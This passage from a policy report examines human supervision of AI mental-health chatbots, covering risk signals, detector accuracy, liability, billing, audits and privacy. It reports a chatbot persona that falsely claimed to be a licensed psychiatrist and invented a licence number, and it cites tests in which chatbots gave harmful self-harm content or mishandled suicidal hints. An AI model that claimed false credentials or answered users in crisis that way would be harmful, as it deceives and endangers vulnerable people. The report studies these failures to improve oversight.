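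Such a trial would need about 740 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points. The Therabot trial had 210 people in total. If the benefit were 2.2 points, as Karyotaki and colleagues estimate for the most depressed of their hypothetical patients, about 100 people in each group would be enough. A trial with severely depressed people would therefore be smaller and more informative, but researchers have tended to exclude them from studies of AI tools.

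## Whether a user's risk can be measured well enough to set supervision

Severely depressed people seem to gain the most from human support, so a service with few clinicians has good reason to concentrate clinicians' time on the users who need it most. The FDA's proposed grid doesn't help much in identifying those users because it grades products rather than people. Stepped care grades people, but it relies on questionnaires that they may fill in only every week or two. To vary supervision by user, a service needs to know which characteristics matter and whether it can detect them in time.

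### Seven characteristics that might justify closer supervision

Little evidence links users' characteristics to harm from AI tools. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that few studies separate users by diagnosis, symptoms or length of use. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and conversations in which researchers pretended to be users.

Symptom severity is easy to measure but hard to link to harm. In the Spring Health pilot, Graupensperger and colleagues estimated that someone with a depression score of 15 would improve by 0.84 standard deviations in two weeks, compared with 0.32 for the average participant. The pilot had no comparison group, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway, so this result doesn't show that chatbots suit severely depressed people, but nor does it suggest that severity makes a chatbot dangerous. A high score is a better reason to offer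 someone a human guide than to expect the tool to harm them.

Current suicidal thoughts are a much stronger reason for supervision, since a bad reply could contribute to a death. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of general-purpose and companion chatbots. The chatbots did best when the risk was obviously low or high, and worse when it was intermediate or ambiguous. In one test, they responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to messages that only hinted at suicide.

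Detecting that a user is in danger doesn't ensure that they get help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Even a referral may not achieve much. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had suggested one.

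For psychosis and mania, the best evidence comes from Danish psychiatric records. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, researchers searched clinicians' notes and found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. They judged that 38 had experienced potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions (11 cases). Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who worked on the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that we now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

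That seems a sensible precaution, but the study can't show how common the problem is, because clinicians write about chatbots only when the subject comes up. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, also warns that reports of this kind cannot establish that a chatbot caused or worsened anyone's psychosis. In the American Academy collection, Arthur Kleinman would restrict the use of AI tools by people with psychotic disorders. Holly Dubois replies that people with bipolar disorder don't have persistently poor judgement, and that more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist. Basing supervision on a person's current condition, and checking more often on people with a past diagnosis, can address both concerns.

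Young age is a plausible risk factor. Zuromski and colleagues argue that adolescents are especially sensitive to reward and social approval, so they may be more susceptible to chatbots designed to keep people talking. In one test, researchers posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, and the chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time. But none of the research they reviewed examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

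The evidence on substance use is the weakest. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes one patient, and the chatbot was only one of several factors in the deterioration. Intoxication can make people more impulsive, which is a reason to take other warning signs more seriously. But little research has examined how it affects conversations with AI.

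Isolation and heavy use often occur together, so they are difficult to separate. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. It defines problematic use by signs such as emotional dependency and withdrawal. The correlation could arise because chatbots make people withdraw, because lonely and distressed people turn to them, or both. Whatever the cause, an isolated user has fewer people around who would notice a crisis.

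The table shows how a tool could learn about each characteristic and what it might get wrong.

| Characteristic | How a tool could learn of it | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | Regular questionnaires | Misses people who stop answering as they get worse |
| Suicidal thoughts | Direct questions; detection in messages | Misses hints and denials; some questionnaires, such as the PHQ-8, leave out the question |
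| Psychosis or mania | Clinic records; messages about being watched or no longer needing sleep | Misses users who describe a delusion calmly, as a fact |
| Age | Clinic records; age checks | Treats children who claim to be adults as adults |
| Substance use | Clinic records; direct questions | Misses users who fear judgement or legal trouble |
| Isolation | Asking whom the user would call in a crisis | Misses people who live with others but confide in nobody |
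| Heavy or growing use | The tool's own logs | Misses use of other chatbots; flags people who are diligently practising exercises |

Only the last of these can be measured without a clinic's records or the user's cooperation. None of the research above gives a tested cut-off for any of them, such as a number of hours a week at which chatbot use becomes dangerous. There is also a serious objection to combining all seven into one risk score.

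### The objection from suicide prediction

Researchers have tried for decades to sort patients by their risk of suicide, with poor results. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, therefore tells professionals in its self-harm guideline, NG225, not to use "global risk stratification into low, medium or high risk" to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. It also tells them not to use risk questionnaires and scales for either purpose.

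The guideline is still current, and NICE's last review, in August 2024, changed only its presentation. NHS England's later guidance, "Staying Safe from Suicide", also moves away from sorting patients by risk, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*.

NICE's self-harm guideline (NG225) is not mandatory, and it covers only people who have self-harmed, so it doesn't apply to most chatbot users. It also has no guidance on how closely clinicians should supervise software. But a clinic that gave its "high-risk" self-harm patients a therapist and its "low-risk" ones an unsupervised chatbot would be using a risk category to decide who gets treatment from a person, which is very close to what NICE advises against.

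Machine learning has not yet measured suicide risk well enough to set supervision. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who later died by suicide and 5% of those who did not. Only 6% of the people flagged died by suicide.

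Those rates mean that among 1,000 patients, seven of whom will die by suicide within a year (about the average rate in those studies), the algorithm would flag about 53, including three of the seven. It would label the other four low-risk. If the clinic gave those four less supervision because of the label, the algorithm would have made their situation worse.

Some published algorithms look much better than this because of how researchers tested them. In case-control studies, researchers select people who have self-harmed and people who haven't, often in equal numbers. Algorithms caught 82% of self-harm cases in these studies, compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias and found the algorithms no more accurate than older questionnaires.

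They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Everyone who goes to hospital after self-harm should instead get an assessment of their needs, help with the problems that can be changed, and effective aftercare.

A reasonable counterargument is that risk scores can still help a service decide whom to contact. In one of the studies, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A service that could phone only 5% of its patients would reach far more people in danger by using those scores than by choosing at random. Spittal and colleagues also cite a simulation in which follow-up contact could be cost-effective even if the algorithm identified only 17% of cases. They reply that many of the people it missed could have benefited too.

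The two positions are compatible if a service uses risk scores only to add help. It could make an extra phone call to a user with a high score, but it should give everyone the standard alerts and human contact, whatever their score.

### Responding to danger without predicting deaths

Supervision doesn't have to depend on predicting who will die. When the woman in the earlier example wrote that she had been counting her sleeping tablets, she needed someone to ask whether she was safe, which didn't require an estimate of her chance of dying within a year. By then, a risk score from the start of the conversation would have been of little use.

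NICE's advice fits this approach well because it asks professionals to respond to what a person is saying and needs now. NICE tells them to establish whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety, and to prioritise a referral to mental health professionals when the person's distress is rising or they ask for more support. It still wants mental health professionals to discuss risk in every full assessment, through what it calls a risk formulation.

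Spittal and colleagues' results don't contradict this approach either, because their review excluded studies that measured only suicidal thoughts and so doesn't show how well software detects that someone is suicidal now. However, Zuromski and colleagues describe research on real-time detection in consumer chatbots, the kind most people use, as "virtually nonexistent".

Predicting something more common than suicide may still be useful. Dubois describes a system for people with severe mental illness in which software predicted how severe patients' symptoms would be, and therapists saw them more or less often based on the prediction. An error in predicting suicide may become apparent only when someone dies, but a therapist can see and correct an error in a symptom forecast at the next appointment.

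A service could therefore attach a specific response to each sign instead of adding the signs together. A clinician would call a user who mentions a plan for suicide, while the chatbot might ask someone whose use has doubled how they are sleeping. But the software that detects these signs will still make mistakes, and how many it makes depends heavily on who uses the tool.

### Why the same alert works better in a clinic

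Here "in danger" means that a clinician who read the user's messages would want to contact the user that day. The table shows results for a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which means it flags 90% of users in danger and 1% of everyone else. It covers two hypothetical services, a general-purpose chatbot with 1,000,000 users, 0.15% of whom are in danger, and a clinic with 10,000 patients, 5% of whom are. The 0.15% matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the other figures are illustrative.

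| | General-purpose chatbot | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| In danger | 1,500 | 500 |
| True alerts | 1,350 | 450 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 95 |
| All alerts | 11,335 | 545 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 83% |
| People in danger whom the detector misses | 150 | 50 |

The detector is equally accurate in both places, but a much smaller share of the general-purpose chatbot's users are in danger, so most of its alerts there are false. It wrongly flags 1% of the users who are not in danger, which is nearly 10,000 people. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each alert, they would need about 84 minutes to find each person in danger, compared with 12 minutes in the clinic.

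Alerts to clinicians are workable in a clinic like this one because most of them are true, which gives staff good reason to keep taking them seriously, and because staff know the patients and can phone them. Not every clinic would have this advantage, since the proportion of true alerts depends on the share of patients in danger. If only 0.5% of the 10,000 patients were in danger, as might be the case in a service for mild anxiety, about 31% of alerts would be true.

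Having a clinician phone everyone the general-purpose chatbot's detector flags would be impractical. But even if only 12% of its alerts are correct, the detector could still be good enough to trigger a gentler first response, such as having the chatbot ask directly about suicidal thoughts. If that question cleared 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 10% of the flagged people who were in danger, clinicians would get about 2,200 alerts instead of 11,335, and 55% of them would be correct. However, the system would miss 285 of the 1,500 people in danger instead of 150. The service should be more certain before using a more intrusive or expensive response, because an unnecessary question does little harm, while sending the police to the home of someone who isn't in danger could be traumatic.

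OpenAI acknowledges the same difficulty and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, when even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The problem is worse for a detector that judges each message separately. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and at that rate only about 4% of our assumed detector's alerts would be correct.

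Small differences in specificity also greatly change the share of alerts that are true. At 99.9% specificity, 57% of the chatbot's alerts would be true, but at 95% only about 3% would be. In the clinic, nearly half of alerts would still be true at 95%. The test of ASTRA, the monitor discussed earlier, included too few conversations without thoughts of self-harm to tell these levels apart. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need about 3,000 such conversations without one false alarm to show that its specificity was at least 99.9%. A regulator should therefore ask how many conversations without thoughts of self-harm a company tested, as well as how many crises its detector caught.

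### Checking again as people change

A questionnaire at sign-up gives a service a first estimate of a user's risk, but that estimate soon goes out of date. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbot safety, argues that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A minority of users seem to drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Before that, they may lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people, even if no single message looks unsafe.

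Williams and colleagues see promise in SIM-VAIL for tracking such changes. The framework is designed to find conversations in which a series of supportive replies gradually increases a user's vulnerability. It might detect a case like that of the man who asked every night about his racing heart.

A user's activity is often better compared with their own past activity than with an average. Two hours a day might be normal for one person but a sudden increase from ten minutes for another. A service could repeat its questionnaire every two weeks and check sooner if use rises sharply, moves into the night or stops after a bad conversation. The PHQ-9 asks about the previous two weeks, so it can't replace detecting risk during a conversation.

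Some changes in a person's life justify closer supervision for everyone who goes through them. Spittal and colleagues report a self-harm rate of 2.1% in the first four weeks after people leave a psychiatric hospital and 6.5% over the first year, so about a third of the year's risk falls in the first month. A clinic could have a clinician follow every discharged patient's chatbot use for that month, without having to predict who will self-harm, then reduce supervision for patients who are doing well.

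It must also be possible to reduce supervision. If one alarming message led to months of daily review, clinicians would soon be monitoring many people who had recovered. When clinicians increase supervision, they could set an end date and decide then whether the user still needs it.

### Languages and groups that a detector may miss

A detector's average accuracy can hide poor results for some users. Zuromski and colleagues found that nearly all research evaluating chatbots on suicide has focused on English-speaking contexts, and that no evaluation framework is designed specifically for young people. Williams and colleagues write that the text used to train language models reflects culturally narrow ideas of distress and often includes stigmatising attitudes to schizophrenia and addiction.

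Olisaeloka and colleagues describe Carebot, whose makers adapted its emotion detection to the local language and culture in Malaysia. Wellness Buddy, a chatbot for Kenyan students, used publicly available conversations that had not been adapted for those students. Neither description shows how many people in danger each system would miss.

Suppose 10% of the 1,500 people in danger in the earlier example write in a language the detector handles less well than English. The detector could catch 92% of the English speakers and only 72% of the others and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. A company that published only the average would not reveal that the detector missed 28% of the people writing in other languages, compared with 8% of the English speakers.

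Companies should therefore report sensitivity and false alarms separately for each language and age group they serve, using examples that native speakers have written or checked. Translating English test messages would be cheaper but could miss the indirect ways people express suicidal thoughts in another language. Until a company has those results, it could give the affected users easier access to a person. It could also decline to serve them, as Limbic does by requiring patients in Unpacked to speak English, but those it excludes would get no benefit from the tool.

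### Whether users say less when someone is watching

Every method so far depends partly on what users are willing to write, and supervision could change what they disclose. Many people already keep suicidal thoughts from professionals. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites a meta-analysis in which only 44% of mental health patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. In the *Non-disclosing youth* survey, about 26% of participants said they had kept suicidal thoughts from a mental health professional because they worried the professional wouldn't keep them confidential.

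Some of these people may tell a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT over several months, but her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her therapist might have been able to help if given access to those conversations, but Rottenberg might not have written them if she had known her therapist could read them.

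Evidence is mixed on whether people disclose more to a machine than to a person. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues in which people were more open about personal matters when a machine rather than a person ran the agent they talked to. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, young people tended to see a chatbot as more private than a human therapist. However, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites other research suggesting that distrust of machines may outweigh this effect in health care.

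None of these studies compared the same therapy chatbot with and without a clinician reading the conversations. Therabot's staff reviewed every reply, and they still had to respond to participants who expressed suicidal thoughts. Supervision therefore doesn't stop everyone from disclosing such thoughts, but the trial can't show how many other participants withheld them.

Supervision could still be justified even if it made users substantially less open. Suppose that monitoring led a fifth of the 1,500 people in danger to hide it. The detector would then find 1,080 of them instead of 1,350. That is a serious loss, but without monitoring no clinician would learn about any of them. Whether monitoring is justified depends on whether the help those 1,080 people receive outweighs the harm to the 300 who now have nowhere to speak freely. If alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads at night, the help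 probably doesn't outweigh the harm.

People may fear how a service will respond to their messages more than they fear having them read. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, volunteers said texters fear that the service will call the police, an ambulance or their school. One guessed that about 75% of texters in high-risk situations end the conversation when volunteers start asking for their surname or location, though he warned that his figure wasn't data. A service could prevent some of these exits by asking for a phone number and an emergency contact at sign-up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, similarly told NPR (2026) that it would be ideal to offer ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature to all users before an emergency.

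Secret monitoring wouldn't deter people from confiding at first, but it would betray their trust, and many would stop confiding in such tools once they found out. It would be better to explain in plain language who can read a conversation, what would prompt them to read it, and when they would contact someone else without the user's permission. A company could randomly assign new users to different versions of that explanation and compare how many in each group later disclose suicidal thoughts. It could also test whether people are more open when only a duty clinician sees alerts than when their own therapist can read everything.

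## Who is responsible, who pays and how compliance could be checked

Supervising an AI tool creates legal duties as well as work. A therapist who can read everything a client tells a chatbot, for example, may have to explain why they missed a message. Clinicians will be reluctant to take on the duties or the work without clear limits and pay.

### Liability for a missed alert

In a US malpractice claim, the patient generally has to show that the professional owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and harmed them as a result. No published US ruling seems to cover a clinician who missed an alert from a therapy chatbot, so courts would have to apply these ordinary rules.

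Suppose the woman with the sleeping tablets had been using her clinic's chatbot, and it alerted her therapist at 10.58 p.m. She took the tablets at 2 a.m., and the therapist opened the alert at 8 a.m. A court would ask whether a competent therapist would have been watching for alerts overnight. If the clinic had told her clearly that nobody read alerts until morning, the therapist would have a reasonable defence. If the clinic had promised round-the-clock monitoring, she would have a much stronger claim against the clinic. Her lawyer would still have to prove that a call at 11 p.m. would probably have kept her safe, which is difficult.

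A therapist who opened the alert at 10.59 and dismissed it would be more exposed, because the log would show that they had seen it. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide on the website of *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, says clinicians remain accountable for decisions informed by AI. It also warns them about negligent delegation, which here would mean giving software a task that a competent clinician would not have trusted it with.

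A regulator's permission doesn't remove this risk. Holland & Knight points out that Utah's October 2026 agreements with companies testing AI in health care suspend only certain state licensing rules. They don't protect against malpractice claims or change the standard of care.

### The duty to act on what one could have read

Liability is less predictable when a conversation set off no alert but the therapist could have read it. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The duty covered dangers that a therapist should have recognised as well as those they did. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat to the therapist. It is unclear whether a patient who types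 a threat to his clinic's chatbot has communicated it to a therapist who hasn't read it.

Nobody could reasonably expect therapists to read every conversation their clients have with an AI tool. If a therapist had 40 clients who each had three conversations a week, and each conversation took ten minutes to read, the therapist would spend 20 hours a week reading. A clinic should therefore set a written policy on what its therapists will read and how soon, and tell its clients. The policy wouldn't bind a court, but it would help show what was reasonable, and it would count against a therapist who ignored it.

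Clients also tell therapists about chatbots the therapists have no access to. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* cites a 2026 APA survey in which 39% of psychologists reported that patients used AI to diagnose themselves. Rhode Island already expects professionals to monitor the safety of clients who disclose such use. Without the transcripts, a therapist can do little more than ask clients regularly about their use and record the answers.

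### Dividing responsibility

A fair division would hold each party responsible for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its instructions and the risk detector | Testing, accurate claims about the detector, and prompt warnings about faults and updates | The chatbot answers the remark about the sister with a breathing exercise |
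| Employer (the clinic or company offering the tool) | Staffing, hours, caseloads and contracts | Enough trained people on duty, a route to crisis care, and an honest description of the supervision | Nobody is on duty to read the 10.58 alert |
| Supervising professional | Their own judgement about the conversations they open | Careful reading, action on danger, good records, and telling the employer when the workload is unsafe | They close the alert after reading only the last message |

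Rhode Island's law is closer to this division than Maine's, which holds clinicians responsible even for software they usually can't inspect or change. But Maine's rule gives them a strong reason to choose tools carefully.

US employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, but often not for that of independent contractors. A platform that uses contractors as therapists could therefore leave the therapists with most of the risk. The supervision contract should specify who pays for a missed alert, and clinicians should ask before signing whether their malpractice insurance covers this work.

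Courts have only begun to consider the developer's share of responsibility. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The family later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot was defective. A New York bill would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the bill passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026 and went to the Assembly. Violations could cost an operator up to $15,000 a day, but users could not sue under the bill.

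### Users without a clinician, and users in another state

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences compares using a language model for therapy without a clinician to taking an over-the-counter treatment. If the therapy goes wrong, the user has no therapist to hold responsible and would usually have to bring a claim against the company.

A clinician employed by the company to answer alerts may take on a legal duty by phoning a user, because US law generally expects people who undertake to help someone to do so with reasonable care. A company that reads alerts and handles one badly could therefore face a claim that a company with no monitoring would avoid. Lawmakers could remove this incentive not to monitor by making monitoring compulsory. They could also protect clinicians from liability when they follow an agreed procedure in good faith.

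A company with users across the United States also has to deal with state licensing, because mental health professionals generally need permission to practise in the state where the patient is at the time. Agreements between states help, and more than 40 states had joined PSYPACT, the agreement for psychologists, by 2025. But PSYPACT doesn't cover a social worker on the same night team.

Reading a sample of anonymous transcripts to improve the software probably does not count as treating the people who wrote them, but phoning a user to assess whether she is suicidal probably does. A duty clinician in Arizona might therefore be free to review the woman's conversation but need permission from her state to assess her by phone. Exceptions for emergencies vary, so a national service needs either a team licensed in every state or a procedure for passing users to local help.

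The United Kingdom avoids this problem by registering psychologists nationally, but UK law does not restrict who may call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist. A British supervision rule would have to name the registers it accepts, or a company could employ almost anyone as a supervisor.

### Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI

Pennsylvania's May 2026 case over Emilie, a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, shows how far licensing law can reach when no professional is involved. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose Emilie, which the site described as a doctor of psychiatry, and told it he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, said that assessing whether medication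 could help was within its remit as a doctor, and then gave him a false licence number. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. In its suit against Character.AI, the state is seeking a preliminary injunction and a cease-and-desist order, but no damages (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* says the case followed an investigation by a state task force on AI and unlicensed practice.

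*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's similar test, in which chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The test shows that an outsider can find this violation with little more than an account and some questions. It doesn't show how often ordinary users meet a doctor character, because the reporter sometimes had to write a description to create one.

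Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen argue in an essay published by the Petrie-Flom Center that Emilie is an unusually easy case. The state only needs to show that the chatbot claimed to be a doctor, and companies can train their chatbots not to make that claim. If a chatbot never claims a licence, a court would have the much harder task of deciding when a supportive conversation becomes medical practice.

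The case was still pending on 18 August (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*), and no ruling seems to have been published by early December. By then Character.AI, which had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, was being broken up. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

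Bankruptcy does not usually stop a regulator from enforcing public safety rules, so Pennsylvania may be able to continue its case. But an order against the old company might not bind the new owner, which plans to keep the platform running. The state could sue the new owner if its chatbots also claimed to be licensed. The case has not yet set a precedent.

### The shortage of clinicians

A rule requiring professionals to supervise chatbots would draw on a workforce that is already too small. The US Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in August 2024 that about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, lived in areas short of mental health professionals. That year it also projected shortages of about 88,000 mental health counsellors and 79,000 psychologists by 2037.

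The 122 million figure is a limited guide to the supply of supervisors, because most shortage areas qualify on their number of psychiatrists alone, and a counsellor or social worker could review many chatbot conversations. The United States had about 450,000 jobs for mental health, behavioural disorder and substance use counsellors in 2023. The 6,600 readers estimated earlier for ChatGPT equal about 1.5% of those jobs. Hiring that many is feasible in theory, but every hour they spent reviewing would be an hour they could have spent seeing patients, and they would still need colleagues to contact the people in danger.

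England has a similar problem. The National Audit Office found that the NHS mental health workforce grew by 22% between 2016–17 and 2021–22, while referrals grew by 44%. About 1.2 million people were waiting for community mental health services in June 2022. An English clinic that assigns therapists to read transcripts should expect its waiting list to grow unless the tool saves them at least as much time as the reading takes.

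### Whether anyone pays for review

Medicare has had payment codes for digital mental health treatment since January 2025 (Sidley, *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices*, 2025). G0552 covers supplying the device and teaching the patient to use it. G0553 covers the first 20 minutes a clinician spends managing its use each month, and G0554 covers each additional 20 minutes.

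The billing clinician must diagnose the patient, order the device, cover the cost of supplying it and use it as part of a treatment plan they already manage. The device needs a specific kind of FDA clearance. To receive the monthly payment, the clinician must also communicate with the patient or a caregiver at least once that month, for example by phone.

G0553 pays roughly $50 and comes close to covering transcript review, because time spent reviewing what the patient entered counts towards the required 20 minutes. A therapist who reads for 14 minutes and phones the patient for six can bill for it, but one who reads for 12 minutes, finds nothing wrong and makes no call is paid nothing. That could encourage unnecessary calls or discourage brief checks on patients who are doing well.

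These codes don't pay for most supervision of generative AI, because they require FDA clearance, which wellness apps and products in the TEMPO pilot don't have. They also don't pay a company's staff to read random samples or wait for alerts at night. ACCESS, the Medicare programme that pays for Limbic's Unpacked, pays a fixed amount per patient, so every hour of review reduces what the company keeps.

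Medicare's payments for collaborative care are a better model. A doctor's practice can bill Medicare monthly for a care manager who follows patients with depression and for a psychiatrist who reviews the caseload, usually without meeting the patients. Medicare could similarly pay a clinic to supervise a group of chatbot users, provided the clinic met targets for response times and sampled review.

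Employers often pay mental health companies a fee for each employee or each session. The company then pays for review out of its margin unless the contract specifies it. A large employer has enough bargaining power to demand figures on night-time alerts and withhold part of the fee if the company misses its targets. A free chatbot has no paying customer to make such demands, so its owner would have to fund supervision from other income.

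### What an inspector could verify

A clinician can satisfy a sign-off rule by clicking "approve" without reading the transcript. Holland & Knight warns that human review may give little legal protection if it is nominal, delayed or unable to change the recommendation. An inspector can sometimes detect nominal review from timestamps. A 1,200-word transcript takes about five minutes to read, so a clinician who signs off 60 of them in an hour cannot have read them all. But a clinician who leaves each transcript open for five minutes while answering email would pass that check.

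A better rule would set duties that an inspector can measure, and anticipate how companies might meet them on paper.

| Duty | What the inspector examines | How a company could meet it on paper | A stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each output | Record of approvals | Approve without reading | Add planted errors and count how many the clinicians reject |
| Answer alerts quickly | Time from alert to response | Click "acknowledged" and do nothing | Measure time until someone contacts the user or records why contact was unnecessary |
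| Review a set share of conversations | Access logs and reviewers' notes | Choose short, uneventful conversations | Let the inspector draw the random sample |
| Catch planted test cases | Share caught | Warn reviewers or use obvious errors | Have outsiders write the cases and keep the dates secret |
| Report adverse events | Reports and alert records | Define harm narrowly or avoid looking for it | Set one definition and check a random sample for unreported events |

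Averages can hide the most serious failures. Suppose a service answers 90 daytime alerts in five minutes each and ten night-time alerts in nine hours each. Its median response time is five minutes, although one in ten alerts went unanswered until morning. The service should report response times for night-time alerts separately, along with its slowest responses.

Estimating a catch rate reliably also takes enough planted cases. If clinicians catch 35 of 50, as in the earlier example, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. Catching 140 of 200 narrows the range to about 63% to 76%. A regulator shouldn't close a small clinic over one batch of poor results, but it could combine a year's results and investigate if the overall rate is still poor.

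An inspector could test the whole system with a drill, repeating the woman's messages from a test account at the same hour on a Tuesday evening and timing how long it took for someone to phone. This would reveal an unread inbox or an out-of-date phone number, which no transcript audit would find. The inspector would need to stop the drill before anyone called an ambulance, and keep drills rare enough not to delay help for real users.

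Careful services find more adverse events, so a regulator should punish late or missing reports instead of high totals. In the American Academy collection, Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot, wants companies to publish summaries of how their tools perform in use. Arthur Kleinman wants human experts from outside the AI intervention to assess its outcomes. Publishing results that outsiders have checked would satisfy both and help clinics choose between products.

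### Privacy when professionals read conversations

Inspectors and reviewers have to read conversations that users may have thought were private. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most clinics, insurers and the contractors that handle their records. It generally lets a clinic use transcripts for treatment and quality review without asking permission each time, but quality reviewers should see no more than they need. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a consumer app that isn't run by or for a clinic or insurer.

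Other laws partly fill the gap. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission required BetterHelp, an online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million after accusing it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. Holland & Knight reports that California's AB 1979 will treat businesses offering consumer "health care chatbots" as health providers under the state's medical confidentiality law.

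Consent should cover who may read the conversations and how the data will be handled, not only that "a professional may review your conversations". A client might accept her therapist reading everything but object to strangers at the company doing so. The guide on *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*'s website advises clinicians to find out how a tool stores and shares data, and whether its developer uses the data to improve the model, then discuss this with patients.

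Reviewers who only judge the chatbot's replies don't need the user's name, but whoever answers an alert needs the name and a phone number. Even with the name removed, a reviewer from the same town could recognize a user from a transcript that mentions her job, her missed shifts and her sister. The company should therefore log everyone who opens a transcript and let users see that log.

Auditors need companies to keep transcripts, but deleting them better protects privacy. A company could keep flagged conversations and a random sample for a fixed period, and delete the rest sooner unless they form part of a clinical record. That would limit what a hacker could steal and what a buyer could acquire if the company failed.

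Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why the last point matters. *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a coalition of states objected on 20 November to the transfer of users' chats, some of which disclose self-harm or suicidal thoughts or resemble therapy. The states say that once the sale is complete, the contract would not oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data. *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that a judge had already approved a privacy ombudsman for the case, but with a narrower role than the states wanted.

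In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company replies that the buyer will run the platform, not trade in data, and that chat histories must be transferred so people can keep using their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18. But teenagers who claimed to be adults when they signed up may not be identified as minors, so their chats could be transferred too. The court scheduled its hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

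A supervision law that makes companies store therapeutic conversations should also specify what happens to those conversations when a company closes or changes owners. It could require the company to ask each user before transferring their chats, and to delete the chats of anyone who doesn't agree. Clinical records would need a separate rule, because clinics usually have to keep them for years. A licensed custodian could hold those records and give patients access.

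## A worked supervision plan with its staffing

An imaginary clinic can show how alerts, samples and closer follow-up might fit together, and how many clinicians they would need. The clinic offers its patients a chatbot between appointments, whose 10,000 users have 30,000 conversations a week. The plan is an illustration, and no regulator, professional body or company has adopted it. Some of its numbers come from published data on services, and the rest are assumptions that a real clinic should replace with its own figures.

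### Three levels of supervision

| Level | Who enters it | What a professional reviews | Response time | Moving up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | Everyone who doesn't meet a condition below | Alerts, and a sample of conversations | Someone opens each alert within 15 minutes, day or night | Up as soon as a condition below appears |
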